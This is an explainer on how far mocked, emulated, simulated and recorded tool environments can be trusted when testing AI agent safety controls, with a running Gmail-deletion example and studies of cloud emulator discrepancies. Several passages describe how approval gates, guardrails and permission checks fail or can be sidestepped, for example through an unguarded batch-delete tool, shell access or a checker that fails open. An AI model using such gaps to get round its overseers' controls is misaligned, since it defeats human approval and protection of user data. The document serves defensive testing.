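# How far mocked tool environments can be trusted when testing agent safety controls

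## What does a mocked tool environment replace?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. It acts by calling tools, which are ordinary software that can send mail, query a database or run a shell command. The system that carries out a call, such as a mail server or a cloud storage service, is the tool's backend. Because a wrong call can do damage, developers add safety controls to agents. A safety control is any mechanism meant to prevent, hold, stop, undo or record a harmful action.

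Testers of those controls usually replace some or all of the real backends with imitations, creating a mocked environment. Software engineers have tested ordinary programs this way for decades. The results are harder to judge with agents because a model chooses its next action based on what the imitation returns, and because quite a few controls only work if the real backend behaves in a particular way.

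### The agent loop

The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema that describes its inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Software around the model runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result, and the process repeats until the model stops asking for tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, states that the model never runs anything on its own and receives only the schema and the returned result, never the code behind them.

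Mocking is possible because a model can't tell a mail server from a short script that returns the same results. Strands Agents' *Agent loop*, a guide to a toolkit for building agents, explains that the software validates a tool request, looks the tool up in a registry, runs it and formats the result. A tester can therefore register a different function under the same name without changing the model or the rest of the loop.

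Web search and a few other tools have no such spot, because Anthropic runs their code on its own servers and the developer never constructs the result. To mock these tools, a tester has to build a substitute first, and is then testing a slightly different agent.

### Kinds of control

Controls attach to this loop at different places. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists input filters, permission gates, sandboxes that confine what a tool can reach, runtime monitors, rollback hooks, channels through which a person can approve an action or take over, and audit logs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes guardrails, which automatically check the agent's input, output or tool behaviour, from human review, which pauses the run until a person or a policy approves or rejects an action. Under human review, the model can still decide that the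 action is needed. Governments have begun to recommend similar controls. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 announcement by the country's digital ministry, names human-approval checkpoints, access to whitelisted services and baseline testing.

The most important thing about a control, for testing, is where it is implemented. An instruction such as "ask before deleting" is in the text the model reads. A guardrail or an approval step is usually in the software around the model. A permission is often enforced by the backend, which refuses calls that the agent's credentials don't cover. Replacing the backend with a mock leaves the instruction and the guardrail in place but removes the permission unless somebody rebuilds it. A developer can also write a check inside the tool's own function. The simulator described in Strands Agents' *Tool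 Simulation* never executes that function's body, so the check is skipped without an error message.

### A mail agent that must ask before deleting

Suppose an agent manages an office worker's Gmail account. It can search, read, label, send and delete emails. Its only control is that it may not delete anything until the worker approves. Whether that control works depends on six steps, and each can fail while the other five work.

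1. The agent proposes a call.
2. The control sees the call, which means that the call passes through the point where the developer installed the control.
3. The control decides.
4. The software enforces the decision.
5. The backend does what the control assumed it would do.
6. Someone can stop the effect, undo it and find it in a log.

The worker types "clear out the old newsletters". The model finds forty messages and writes a delete request for one of them. This step is easy to overlook, but a test in which the model never tries to delete anything provides no evidence about whether the approval works.

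The request then has to reach the control. Suppose the developer attached the approval only to the tool named "delete". An agent could avoid the approval by calling "batchDelete", which is also in Google's client library for Gmail and removes many messages at once. An agent with shell access might also contact Gmail without using the developer's tools.

The rule here is simple because every deletion needs approval, but the decision also depends on the worker's answer. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* shows this pattern with a tool that deletes files. The agent stops with an interrupt, the application shows a person the reason, and the run resumes once the person responds. If the screen shows only "Delete 40 items?", the person's approval is not much of a safeguard.

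Enforcing a safety check means blocking a tool call when the check refuses it or gives no answer. For *ClawsBench*, a benchmark with imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) read the source code of two harnesses, the programs that run an agent's loop. OpenClaw refuses shell commands outside a list of six unless someone approves an exception. Gemini CLI relies on a model-based checker and lets the call through if the checker is switched off or has failed to start. With the same small Gemini model and the same guides to the services' commands, agents took unsafe actions in 48% of safety trials on Gemini CLI and 18% on OpenClaw. Li, Choe and colleagues attribute the gap to how each harness enforces safety, though other differences between the harnesses may explain some of it. They found the gap using only mocked services, so testers can catch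 many enforcement failures inside the harness without connecting the tools to real ones.

Timing is also part of this step. OpenAI lets developers run a guardrail in parallel with the agent to save time, so the agent may have already started working when the guardrail detects a problem.

Now suppose the worker approves the deletion, expecting the newsletters to go to the bin, where mail programs usually put deleted messages. According to Google's *Method* page, Gmail's delete call removes a message immediately and permanently, and Google advises developers to prefer the trash call. The worker's approval rested on a wrong assumption about the backend, which testing the approval screen could not have revealed.

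Suppose the agent has deleted twelve messages containing invoices when the worker notices and presses stop. One question is whether the thirteenth deletion still goes through. Another is whether the twelve messages can be recovered, which is possible if the agent used trash but not if it used delete. A successful delete returns an empty object, so a log that stores only responses would hold twelve empty entries. The log has to store each request, and preferably a copy of the message, before the call goes out. With the batch call, a successful response doesn't even establish that the messages existed.

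### From fixed stub to production

A tester can choose from seven kinds of setting for this agent. They differ in fidelity, which is how closely the responses, resulting state and timing match those of the real backend. The table lists the settings roughly from low to high fidelity and shows what each one exercises at each step. "Assumed" means that the test takes the step for granted.

| Setting | Agent proposes | Control sees | Control decides | Enforcement | Backend behaves as assumed | Stop, undo, log |
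|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stub | Single calls | Mocked tools only | Exercised | Inside the harness | Assumed | Mostly assumed |
| Recording | Along the recorded path | Mocked tools only | Exercised | Inside the harness | Recorded cases only | Mostly assumed |
| Emulator | Exercised | Mocked tools only | Exercised | Inside the harness | By the emulator's rules | On the emulator's state |
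| Model-simulated tool | Exercised | Mocked tools only | Exercised | Inside the harness | Assumed | Mostly assumed |
| Real software in a container | Exercised | All routes in the container | Exercised | Exercised locally | For that version and set-up | Exercised locally |
| Test account | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | For that account | Exercised on disposable data |
| Production | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised | Exercised, on real data |

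A fixed stub gives the same answer whatever the agent does. For the mail agent, it might return an empty object for every deletion and the same forty newsletters for every search, including the ones the agent has just deleted. That is enough to check whether the approval screen appears and whether rejecting the call blocks it. Because the stub has no mailbox behind it, there are no deletions to undo.

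A recording replays stored requests and responses from the real backend during the test. The responses are genuine, but they cover only the path that somebody recorded. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of this approach. It describes a system that reviews an agent's run in stages and halts it before a hazardous action. The researchers applied the system to completed runs and marked where it would have stopped each one, so the stop signal never had to reach a working tool. Before each run, the system lists hazardous operations, and these lists covered about 75% of the operations that experts had marked as hazardous. That figure helps assess the system's decisions, but recorded runs cannot show whether the halt would have arrived in time.

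An emulator is a program that keeps its own state, so later calls depend on earlier ones. The imitation Gmail in *ClawsBench* stores messages, threads and labels in a database. The evaluator saves a copy before each task and compares it with the database afterwards. If an agent deletes a newsletter, its next search will not find it. A test can therefore cover the effect of a deletion and an attempt to reverse it, but the emulator's author may have misunderstood how deletion works in the real service. When Li, Choe and colleagues checked their services against recordings from real accounts, the recurring bugs they had to fix included wrong state changes after a write.

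With a model-simulated tool, a language model writes the response. This method can imitate almost any tool with very little building work. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses it for 281 tools from a production catalogue. But a simulated email tool, for example, may have no stored mailbox, only what the model reads in its prompt. By default, Strands Agents includes the description of the starting state in every prompt, but keeps only the last 20 calls. So a newsletter that the agent deleted at the start of a long session could well be back in the inbox by the end. Accuracy depends heavily on what the simulator is given. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), an OpenAI study, simulated runs went from easy to spot to nearly indistinguishable from real ones when the simulator had past calls and other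 aids.

The order of these middle settings is debatable. A simulator with good material may well beat a careless emulator.

Running real software in a container, an isolated compartment on the tester's machine, removes most of the guesswork about the backend, provided that production runs the same software. This works for a shell or an open-source database, but not for Gmail, which nobody can install, and a different mail server will handle deletion in its own way. For Gmail, the next step up is a test account, a separate account on the real service that holds only invented or disposable data. It lets the tester observe Google's actual deletion, permissions and delays. The tester still has to assume that the worker's account is like the test account, for instance that it has the same retention rules and a mailbox of similar size. Testing in production removes that assumption but puts real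 mail at risk, and a run still exercises only the calls that happen to come up.

Most published safety tests use lower-fidelity environments. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 34 of 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, 4 as containerised, 1 as model-simulated and 1 as live. The sandboxed class is broad and includes a benchmark with 104 synthetic tools. The paper also reports that higher-fidelity benchmarks find more unsafe behaviour, comparing rates of 50–86% on a containerised benchmark with 23.9% on a model-simulated one. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of fidelity, because the two benchmarks also differ in tasks and scoring. It is a reason to run the same test in two settings, but it doesn't justify using the difference to convert results from one setting to another.

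### False passes and false alarms

A difference between the mock and the real backend can make a control look better or worse than it is. In a false pass, the control passes in the mocked environment but would fail on the real backend. For example, if an emulator's delete call moves mail to a bin but the real backend deletes it permanently, an undo control will pass its test and then fail to restore real mail.

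In a false alarm, the control fails in the mocked environment but would work on the real backend. Suppose the mail agent's undo routine has to tell "message not found" from "permission denied", but the mock returns one generic error for both. Tools built from documentation alone behaved in much the same way in *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of emulated personal applications. The routine fails its test, although Gmail would have returned separate errors. False alarms waste engineers' time, but they tend to be discovered because someone investigates the failing test. A false pass is more dangerous for a safety control because few people investigate a test that passes.

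### Why testers mock anyway

The most obvious reason to mock a tool is that failures stay harmless. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how search agents cope with unreliable web pages. Doing this on the live web would have meant pushing bad pages up real search rankings, where other people would also find them, and the researchers object to that on ethical grounds. Instead, they let the agent run a real search and added one generated page to the authentic results, so most of what the agent read was real. The customer-support benchmark paper cites a similar risk of unintended changes to real customer data, and adds that production tools often have no isolated test environment.

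*SafeSearch* also shows how a mock can produce rare faults on demand. In a sample of ordinary searches, 4.3% of top-ranked results came from content farms or similar sites, and across 1,000 health questions, turning search on flipped the agent's yes-or-no answer in 46. Waiting for such faults to occur naturally would therefore be slow. When every test case included a bad page, the attack success rate reached 90.5% for the most vulnerable combination of model and set-up. That rate applies only when the agent is exposed to a bad page, so it doesn't measure how often users meet the problem. For the mail agent, a mock can likewise simulate events that a tester can't trigger on demand in Gmail, such as a time-out after the server has already carried out the deletion.

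Mocked environments also make tests easier to repeat. Shi and colleagues ran their 509 tool-use scenarios in local sandboxes to avoid the downtime, schema drift (changes in the format of a service's requests or responses), network latency and rate limits of live endpoints. They also wanted state they could inspect, no data leakage and no uncontrolled bills. *ClawsBench* ran 7,224 trials, each from a restored copy of the same data, which would be hard to do with a mailbox where deletion is permanent. Simulation can also save time. Li, Fung and colleagues report that an evaluation takes about 15 minutes with model-simulated tools, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox.

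These are good reasons to use a mock, and for comparing one model with another they are almost decisive. For testing a safety control, they are also reasons for caution, because the approval step will have to work through downtime, changed formats, slow replies and rate limits once the agent is in use. A mock can imitate any of these conditions, but only if someone thinks of it beforehand and knows how the real service behaves when it happens.

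### What a mock can settle

A mock can fully test one part of a control, the decision rule, if the inputs are realistic. The rule is a function *f*(*c*, *x*), where *c* is the proposed call, *x* is whatever else the control reads, and the output is allow, hold or block. *f* doesn't depend on anything that happens after the decision. So if a test supplies the same *c* and *x* that production would, a fixed rule gives the same decision whether Gmail, an emulator or nothing stands behind the tool. If the control is itself a language model, its answers vary from run to run, so the tester compares rates.

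How hard the condition is to meet depends on the rule. For "every deletion needs approval", *x* is empty, so a good collection of delete requests is enough for the test. Those requests should come from actual models where possible, because models write calls that a human tester would not think of. In *ClawsBench*, agents without documentation produced over a thousand errors by making up commands. If the rule is instead "deleting starred mail needs approval", *x* includes a label that the control reads from the backend. If the mock reports labels differently from Gmail, the test runs the rule on inputs it will never receive in real use.

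Realistic inputs also have to be capable of causing harm. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if a baseline agent gave the unsafe answer with the bad page present and not with it absent. Without this check, a clean result may mean only that the attack could never have worked. The same filter suits the mail agent. If nothing disappears from the mailbox when the case is run with the approval switched off, a pass with the approval switched on doesn't show that the approval works.

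### Simulation as a product feature

Vendors now build mocking into their own tools. UiPath, which sells automation software, offers simulated tool calls as a preview feature. The developer supplies example inputs and outputs, and a language model writes responses based on them. According to UiPath's *Configuring simulations for agent tools*, simulated runs keep the existing guardrails and execution constraints, so "simulated behavior reflects real-world safety conditions" and agents cannot bypass policy enforcement during testing.

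This is partly true. If the same guardrail code runs on realistic inputs, its decisions carry over to real tools. A simulated run can also show that the guardrail is attached to the right tool and that a block stops the simulated call.

The rest needs evidence that a simulated run cannot provide. A simulated call leaves the real system unchanged whether it is blocked or allowed, so testers cannot check that system for actions that bypassed the guardrail by another route. The backend's effect is even harder to test, because the simulating model works from the developer's own examples. If the developer mistakenly believes that Gmail's delete call is reversible, the examples will reflect that belief, and the simulated deletion will probably be reversible too.

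UiPath also lets developers simulate escalations, the points where an agent hands a matter to a person. For the mail agent, a test of the approval step would then leave out the real worker, who might reply slowly or misread the screen.

Developers can check this in the product by mixing real and simulated runs in one evaluation set, where the traces label each run as real or simulated. A developer could run the same deletion both ways, using a test account for the real run, and compare what is left in the mailbox. UiPath mentions this kind of comparison as a use of the feature but gives no results from it to support the safety claim.

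## How often do service emulators differ from the real service?

*Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of comparison that UiPath only suggests, though for cloud storage instead of agent tools. The researchers sent the same calls to two widely used emulators and to the real services, and 94 of 255 operations (37%) behaved differently.

Cloud emulators are close to a best case for mocking, because their makers try to match the real service and a large community of developers reports faults. A mock mail server written for a single agent test usually gets much less scrutiny.

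The study covers five services imitated by two emulators. Azurite, Microsoft's emulator of Azure Storage, imitates the Blob, Queue and Table services, which store files, messages and simple records respectively. LocalStack, a third-party emulator of Amazon Web Services (AWS), imitates S3, which stores files, and DynamoDB, a database.

### Sending the same calls to both sides

Software engineers call this method differential testing. The tester gives the same input to two systems that should behave alike and investigates every difference. The tester doesn't have to work out the right answer in advance, which helps a lot when the service's code is secret.

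Mazhar and colleagues needed many calls, so they wrote a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs. It starts from default values and changes them within the limits set by the service's OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of its calls. It also identifies which calls depend on others. For example, a call to delete a container (Azure's name for a top-level folder) must follow one that creates it.

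The researchers ran each sequence of calls once on the emulator and once on the cloud. After every call, they compared the status codes (200s mean success, 400s a refused request and 500s a server fault) and any error codes and messages. They also compared the stored data before and after, using checks written separately for each service. Finally, they reproduced each discrepancy and traced its cause in the emulator's source code.

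The fuzzer called the cloud companies' software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries that check some parameters before sending a request. The researchers had started with raw web requests but switched because developers rarely write them and some of the resulting discrepancies can't happen through an SDK. An agent with a shell can send raw requests, so the 37% figure may be too low for agents.

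### What the fuzzer found

| Service | Emulator | Operations | Discrepant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Blob | Azurite | 72 | 31 (43%) |
| Azure Queue | Azurite | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Azure Table | Azurite | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| AWS S3 | LocalStack | 97 | 33 (34%) |
| AWS DynamoDB | LocalStack | 53 | 27 (51%) |

The rates vary so much that the 37% average isn't much use for testing a particular agent. Azurite does well on Table and badly on Blob, so even a single rating for one emulator would be too broad.

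Emulator makers' claims about compatibility are also unreliable. Of the 94 discrepant operations, 37 were fully certified as supported by the emulator's maker. Of these, 22 were in LocalStack and had passed all five kinds of check it uses. Microsoft's *Use the Azurite emulator for local Azure Storage development* says that error messages may differ from Azure's but that the status codes match. Yet Mazhar and colleagues found several calls that Azurite accepted and Azure rejected with a 400.

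The 94 operations produced 98 discrepancies, which the researchers sorted by their effect on a developer. Of these, 35 were false passes. For example, Azurite stores a file when the caller gives a malformed source address, while Azure rejects the call. Another 45 were false alarms, such as LocalStack refusing a valid request to set up an inventory report on an S3 bucket.

The remaining 18 were debugging problems, in which the emulator's error message was misleading or less helpful than the real one. When a caller copies an S3 object using an invalid key, S3 returns a 400 error that identifies the bad key, while LocalStack returns a 500. A developer loses some time over this. An agent can correct the key if the error identifies it, but a 500 may lead it to retry or look for another way to do the job.

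Seven discrepancies were silent, meaning the emulator's response matched the real service's but the stored data didn't. In 44 others, both the response and the stored data differed. There may have been more than seven silent discrepancies, since the researchers could only find one if they had written a check for that piece of state.

### The same comparison with real test suites

Mazhar and colleagues also ran the existing tests of ten open-source projects on both the emulator and the cloud. The projects have 893 tests that call the cloud. In five of the projects, a total of 100 tests gave different results. Of these, 96 passed on the emulator and failed on the cloud, and 4 did the reverse.

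That is a very different split from the fuzzer's 35 false passes and 45 false alarms. I expect selection explains most of the gap, although the study doesn't test this.

Nine of the ten projects use emulators in their routine automated testing, and their tests pass in the default set-up. When a new test fails because of a quirk in the emulator, its author rewrites it, drops it or moves it to the real cloud. Tests that pass because of a quirk stay in, so after a few years the suite has lost most of its false alarms but still has its false passes.

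Two other factors have the same effect. One project, DurableTask, supplied 79 of the 100 differing results, all of them false passes. Without it, false passes still outnumber false alarms 17 to 4, but that ratio rests on few tests. The fuzzer also gave every operation equal weight, whereas the ten projects' tests used only 43 of the 105 Azure operations, and only 12 of those 43 differed from the real service. Features missing from an emulator cause many false alarms in fuzzing, but projects that test on the emulator will tend to avoid those features.

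The same selection happens when a team builds tests for a safety control. If the team adjusts its rollback test on an emulator until it passes, it removes the obvious errors but not the silent ones. Other suites won't have the same 96% figure, but they will probably show a difference in the same direction.

Of the 339 tests that used an operation the emulator handles differently from the real service, only 100 gave a different result. Many of these differences appear only with particular parameter values. An ordinary program tends to send the same values on every run, but a model may choose new ones each time, so an agent could trigger a difference that has never affected a conventional project.

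Developers on two of the projects told the researchers that they always use the real cloud for tests involving operations known to behave differently in the emulator. Mazhar and colleagues built a small tool that automatically chooses which tests to run there. The cost can be low, at least for storage. Running 189 tests from the Orleans project 500 times on Azure cost $74.50.

### Where the differences come from

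Of the 98 discrepancies, 32 came from incomplete specifications, 21 from behaviour the specifications don't cover at all, and 45 from defects in the software.

Emulator developers work from the OpenAPI specification, and Azurite's developers generate part of its code from it. But the specification for Azure Blob gives value constraints for only 63 of 107 parameters. For example, Azure requires the ID of a new lease (a lock on a file) to follow a standard format, but the specification omits this rule and Azurite accepts any text. Similarly, the documentation usually states that a call needs authorisation only in prose, which a code generator can't use. As a result, the emulators often accepted unauthorised requests for private resources or sensitive operations. These cases accounted for 8% of discrepancies.

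The unspecified behaviour mostly concerns timing and resources that don't exist. When a caller deletes a container, Azure accepts the request and finishes the deletion later. If the caller tries to create a container with the same name before then, Azure returns a 409 with a message to try again later. Azurite finishes the deletion before it replies, so the caller can recreate the container immediately. One DurableTask test deletes a container and recreates it straight away, and it passes every time on Azurite and fails on Azure.

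If a bucket has never had an access policy, S3 returns a 404 to a request for the policy's status, while LocalStack reports success and returns an empty policy. Eleven of the S3 discrepancies follow this pattern, in which S3 returns an error for something missing and LocalStack reports success.

Most of the defects are features the emulators don't have yet. These account for 74% of DynamoDB's discrepancies, compared with 16% for S3 and 18% for Azure Storage. For instance, LocalStack rejected a request to back up a DynamoDB table because it didn't recognize the operation. The researchers also found ten ordinary bugs in the emulators, of which the developers had confirmed six and fixed five.

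In two cases the bug was in the real cloud service. An excessively long lease duration made Azure return a 500 error, while its emulator, Azurite, correctly rejected the value. A tester should still count this as a failure of the mock, because the agent will have to handle Azure's actual behavior.

### What the differences do to a safety control

The study's categories are defined for tests that pass when a call succeeds. Because a test of a blocking control passes when the harmful call fails, an emulator error that would otherwise cause a false failure can instead cause a false pass, or the reverse.

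When an emulator lacks a feature, a test of a safety control can pass even though the control doesn't work, whereas a test of an ordinary program would raise a false alarm. For example, a tester might check whether a control stops an agent from deleting a network firewall, using an emulator that can create firewalls but not delete them. The firewall survives whether or not the control works. Running the test with the control switched off would expose the problem, because the firewall would still survive.

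#### Permissions

An agent tidying a company's cloud storage might have credentials that let it read files but not delete them. If it tries to delete a file on an emulator that ignores permissions, the deletion succeeds. A test that checks that deletion is blocked will then fail, which is a false alarm because the real service would have blocked it.

The false passes occur in the tests that don't check for a refusal. If the agent's credentials are too narrow for its job, every task still succeeds on the emulator. The agent then fails in production, and somebody in a hurry may give it much broader access. Because the agent is also never refused access during testing, the tester doesn't learn whether it would stop, ask for help or look for other credentials.

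Loose permission checks are often a deliberate default. According to LocalStack's *IAM Policy Enforcement*, anyone can use every operation in its AWS emulator without authentication until the developer enables enforcement. AWSim's *IAM Policy Enforcement* describes a similar default in another AWS emulator. AWS shows developers how to use its downloadable version of DynamoDB with made-up credentials. Azurite can check a login token's issuer, audience and expiry date, but Microsoft says it doesn't check the signature or the permissions.

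The checks can also vary within one product. The Azure emulator described in LocalStack's *Storage Account* verifies the signature when a request carries a shared key or a signed access token, but for bearer tokens it checks only that a token is present. A tester who tries one kind of credential could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

With enforcement turned on, LocalStack evaluates several kinds of policy together and identifies the one that caused a refusal, which helps catch mistakes in a policy's wording. But it evaluates only the policies that the tester loaded, so the test can't show whether the production account has the same policies or whether the agent can reach some other credential there.

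#### Restoring deleted data

One silent discrepancy occurs when a caller asks to restore a deleted container. Azurite returns the same response as Azure, but it creates a new, empty container, whereas Azure restores the original with its contents.

A rollback control that calls restore and reports success if the response looks right passes on Azurite even though the data is gone. Azure would have restored the data in this case, so the pass happens to be correct, but the test provides no evidence for it. The same test would also pass if the control restored the wrong container, or if it never checked for a restore that failed on the real service.

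A better test opens the restored container and compares its files with the originals. This test fails on Azurite even though the restore works on Azure. It makes more sense to run the test on Azure than to go back to checking only the response, which would remove the one check that could detect lost data.

#### Deletions that are still pending

Azurite deletes containers immediately, which mostly causes false passes. For example, a rollback routine might undo a deletion by recreating the container under its old name and copying the files back from a backup. This works at once on Azurite, but on Azure recreating the container can fail with a 409, and a routine that doesn't wait will give up without restoring the files.

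After a container is deleted, Azurite reliably reports that it is gone. While Azure is still deleting the container, the same request may return either success or a conflict, depending on timing. A monitor that checks once and logs "still there" could miss a deletion that is already under way.

The Azurite emulator can't reproduce the interesting case for a stop command, where the worker presses stop after Azure has accepted a deletion but before the deletion has finished. Azurite has no interval between those two points, so even repeated runs can't show whether the deletion would continue on Azure.

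#### Empty answers

The missing-policy discrepancy can affect a guardrail's decision. Suppose a guardrail reads a bucket's policy status before the agent uploads a confidential file, and the bucket has never had a policy. On LocalStack, the guardrail receives an empty policy and applies its rule. On S3, it receives an error, so the outcome depends on how it handles errors. Blocking the upload is safe but annoying. If the guardrail allows the upload, as Gemini CLI allowed commands when its checker hadn't started, the test on LocalStack was a false pass.

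### How much weight the figures can bear

The study covers two emulators and five storage services from the two largest cloud providers. The researchers suspect that smaller providers' emulators could be worse, and they advise readers to look at overall trends rather than the precise numbers. Their fuzzer may also have missed some discrepancies, although they ran it on each emulator for more than ten hours, until it stopped finding new ones. For the versions they tested, 37% is therefore a minimum. It doesn't estimate how often an agent's calls would go wrong, because many of the discrepant operations are obscure.

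Mazhar and colleagues left out performance, time-outs and network failures, on the grounds that nobody expects a local emulator to reproduce them. That is reasonable for ordinary development, but it is the biggest omission for safety controls, because an approval that expires or a stop command that has to arrive in time depends on these things. Moto, an open-source library that imitates AWS, also doesn't model the latency or throttling of the real services, according to *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026).

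Developers can add some of this behavior to emulators. *AutoGym* (2026), a system for generating agent test environments, includes a cloud emulator that temporarily throttles requests and delays when changes become visible. Its creators have not yet measured how this affects agents. Emulated throttling can show that a control still works under some delay, but not that it would work under the delays in Amazon's real service.

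The available emulators have also changed. Quarkus, a Java software project, published an interview about Floci, a newer emulator whose intended uses include sandboxing AI agents. Floci appeared a week before LocalStack archived its community edition in March 2026. It may or may not have the same discrepancies as the older LocalStack.

### Other emulators

The closest comparable evidence is *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which found that Moto covers 236 of 731 operations, about 32%, across four AWS services. Coverage was highest for DynamoDB, at 68%, and lowest for Network Firewall, at 11%. The paper's examples include the firewall that an agent can create but not delete. LocalStack uses Moto as its backend, so these results aren't fully independent of the earlier study.

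They also describe a known error that could easily mislead a safety test. AWS will not delete a private network while an internet gateway is still attached to it, but the emulator will. An agent would therefore look more destructive on the emulator than it could be in production.

Bhatnagar and colleagues then asked a language model to write an emulator from AWS's documentation. It covered far more operations than Moto, but its responses matched AWS's in only 3 of 12 test sequences. When asked to start a machine that was already running, it reported success, whereas AWS returns an error. Results improved greatly when the researchers made the model describe each resource as a state machine, which lists the states the resource can be in and the calls that change them. Twelve sequences is a small sample, but the errors resemble those in human-written emulators, which also omit checks and report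 success where the real service would refuse.

Agent researchers have had the same problem. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of whether agents stay within their instructions, reports four silent faults in its own sandbox. In one, a query with unfamiliar syntax returned no results instead of an error. In another, a misspelled field name made the sandbox ignore the filter and return the whole database. In a third, every request for a portfolio returned the same plausible figures, so the agent couldn't notice its own mistakes.

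The fourth fault made the agent look safer than it was. The sandbox stored the most compliant records first, so an agent that widened its search beyond its instructions still received only acceptable records. No test failed, and the researchers found the fault by deliberately looking for ways the sandbox might be masking unsafe behaviour. The faults invalidated six pilot runs, and the researchers discarded another 45. This is one small project, but it shows that a discrepancy can cause no test failures and still hide the behaviour a safety test is meant to detect.

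A test environment that runs some tools for real can still be inaccurate in the parts it emulates. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, runs real shell commands in a container but replaces external services with counterparts that follow their "basic functional semantics". Counterparts built to that standard could easily omit permission checks, pending deletions and the handling of missing objects.

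### Failures between real systems

If the emulator studies reflect a general weakness, similar mismatches should also cause failures in production, where no emulator is involved. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) examined 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They found 11 failures in which two systems each behaved correctly by their own specification but didn't work together. Eight of the 11 also disrupted other services.

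In one Google incident, a monitor that was no longer registered reported a usage of zero. An automatic quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut the resources of the service that manages user IDs, causing an outage that spread to Gmail and YouTube. The quota system followed its rule correctly, but the zero didn't reflect actual usage. A guardrail that misreads an empty policy would fail in much the same way.

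Company reports leave out most technical details, so Tang and colleagues also examined 120 failures among seven open-source data systems. Several of them closely match the emulator discrepancies. Flink, which processes streams of data, relied on YARN, which allocates computing resources, to fulfil requests within half a second. When YARN took longer, Flink kept repeating the requests until thousands had piled up and YARN was overloaded. In another case, the data-processing system Spark ignored the security settings for its database connection. In a third, Spark reported failed jobs as successful.

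This supports the view that timing, security settings and misleading success messages are weak points well beyond cloud storage. It doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers started from reported failures. Of the 120 failures, 89 involved a crash or something similar, and Tang and colleagues caution that silent failures are less likely to be noticed and reported. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) adds that, with agents, a silent failure may arise from the whole chain of agent, wrapper, interface and tool, so testing one component at a time can miss it.

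An emulator that followed its specification perfectly could also miss such failures, because both real systems were following theirs. Finding them requires running the real systems together, which developers seldom do. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved another system that Spark depends on. When Tang and colleagues wrote simple tests that passed data between Spark and the database system Hive, they found 15 new discrepancies, even though developers had already fixed many others in that connection.

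## What do recorded tool sessions miss?

A recording contains real responses, including ones that no specification mentions, such as the 409 error Azure returns while a deletion is pending. But the responses come from one day and one account, and an agent under test may make calls that nobody recorded.

### How record-replay works

Suppose a tester records the mail agent clearing out newsletters on a test account and plans to replay the session whenever somebody changes the approval step.

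The tester captures the traffic either as bytes on the network or at the points where the agent's software calls a tool. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records at points the developer marks in the code. For each model call, tool call or routing decision, it stores the input, the output and details such as the model version. If the developer forgets to mark a call, that call runs for real during the replay, so a test of a mail agent could delete real messages.

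Recorded traffic contains access tokens and personal data, so the next step is to remove secrets. Chronicle does this before it stores anything. Once a placeholder has replaced the token, though, the replay will answer a call made with an expired token or with somebody else's. Careless redaction can also remove information that a guardrail needs. If every email address becomes "REDACTED", a rule against sending files to outsiders won't work, because internal and external addresses look the same. This can be avoided by replacing each address with a different invented one and keeping internal and external domains distinct.

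The tester then chooses which parts of a new request must match the recorded one. A strict rule rejects calls that differ only in a timestamp or the order of fields, while a loose rule can return an old success for a changed request. If only the tool's name has to match, a request to delete an invoice gets the response recorded for deleting a newsletter. Gmail's delete call returns an empty object in both cases, so the response doesn't reveal the mismatch. A changed account number usually matters, though field order may not. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, advises testers to ignore format differences deliberately, and not to drop fields just to improve the agreement score.

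During replay, Chronicle matches calls by name and position, so the third call to a tool gets the third stored response. It raises an error if the number of calls differs from the recording, which catches an extra loop or a missing retry. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that this check misses changes in the order of calls. It also misses changed arguments, because it only counts calls.

Finally, the tester needs a rule for requests that match nothing in the recording. Stopping the run is the safest option, but the tester doesn't see what the agent would have done next. Returning a generic error lets the run continue, but the model may conclude that the mail service is down and give up, which makes it look safer than it is. Forwarding the call to the real service gets a genuine response but also causes a real side effect. The harness could also return the closest recorded response or have a language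 model write one. OpenAI's simulator uses a language model, with the original trajectories as a guide.

### Replaying ordinary code

Even ordinary software can behave differently from its own recording. *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (Tiwari, Monperrus and Baudry, 2022) tested a tool called RICK on three open-source Java applications: a route planner, a graph viewer and a PDF library. As an application runs, RICK records what each chosen method received and what other parts of the program returned to it. It then generates tests that rerun the method with mocks returning the recorded values.

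RICK produced 294 tests for 128 methods. Of these, 154 (52.4%) fully reproduced the recorded behaviour, 57 (19.4%) failed at least one check and 83 (28.2%) stopped with an exception. The tests ran the same code on the same inputs as the recording, so the failures came from the replay.

In one case, a method in the route planner loops over a list of points. RICK replaced the list with a mock that didn't reproduce its size, so the loop never ran and the method took a different path. In another case, the PDF library reads from three tables of the same type, and RICK recorded the type but not which table each value came from. A recorder for a mail agent could have the same problem if it stored search results without recording which of two accounts they came from.

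These were calls inside a single program, under workloads the researchers ran themselves, so the percentages don't apply to remote services. The failures were also easy to notice, because a Java method given a bad mock often crashes. But a model that receives an empty list of newsletters will probably report that there are none and finish normally.

### Why agents leave the recording

Conventional code usually makes the same calls each time it gets the same input, but an agent may search before labelling on one run and after labelling on the next.

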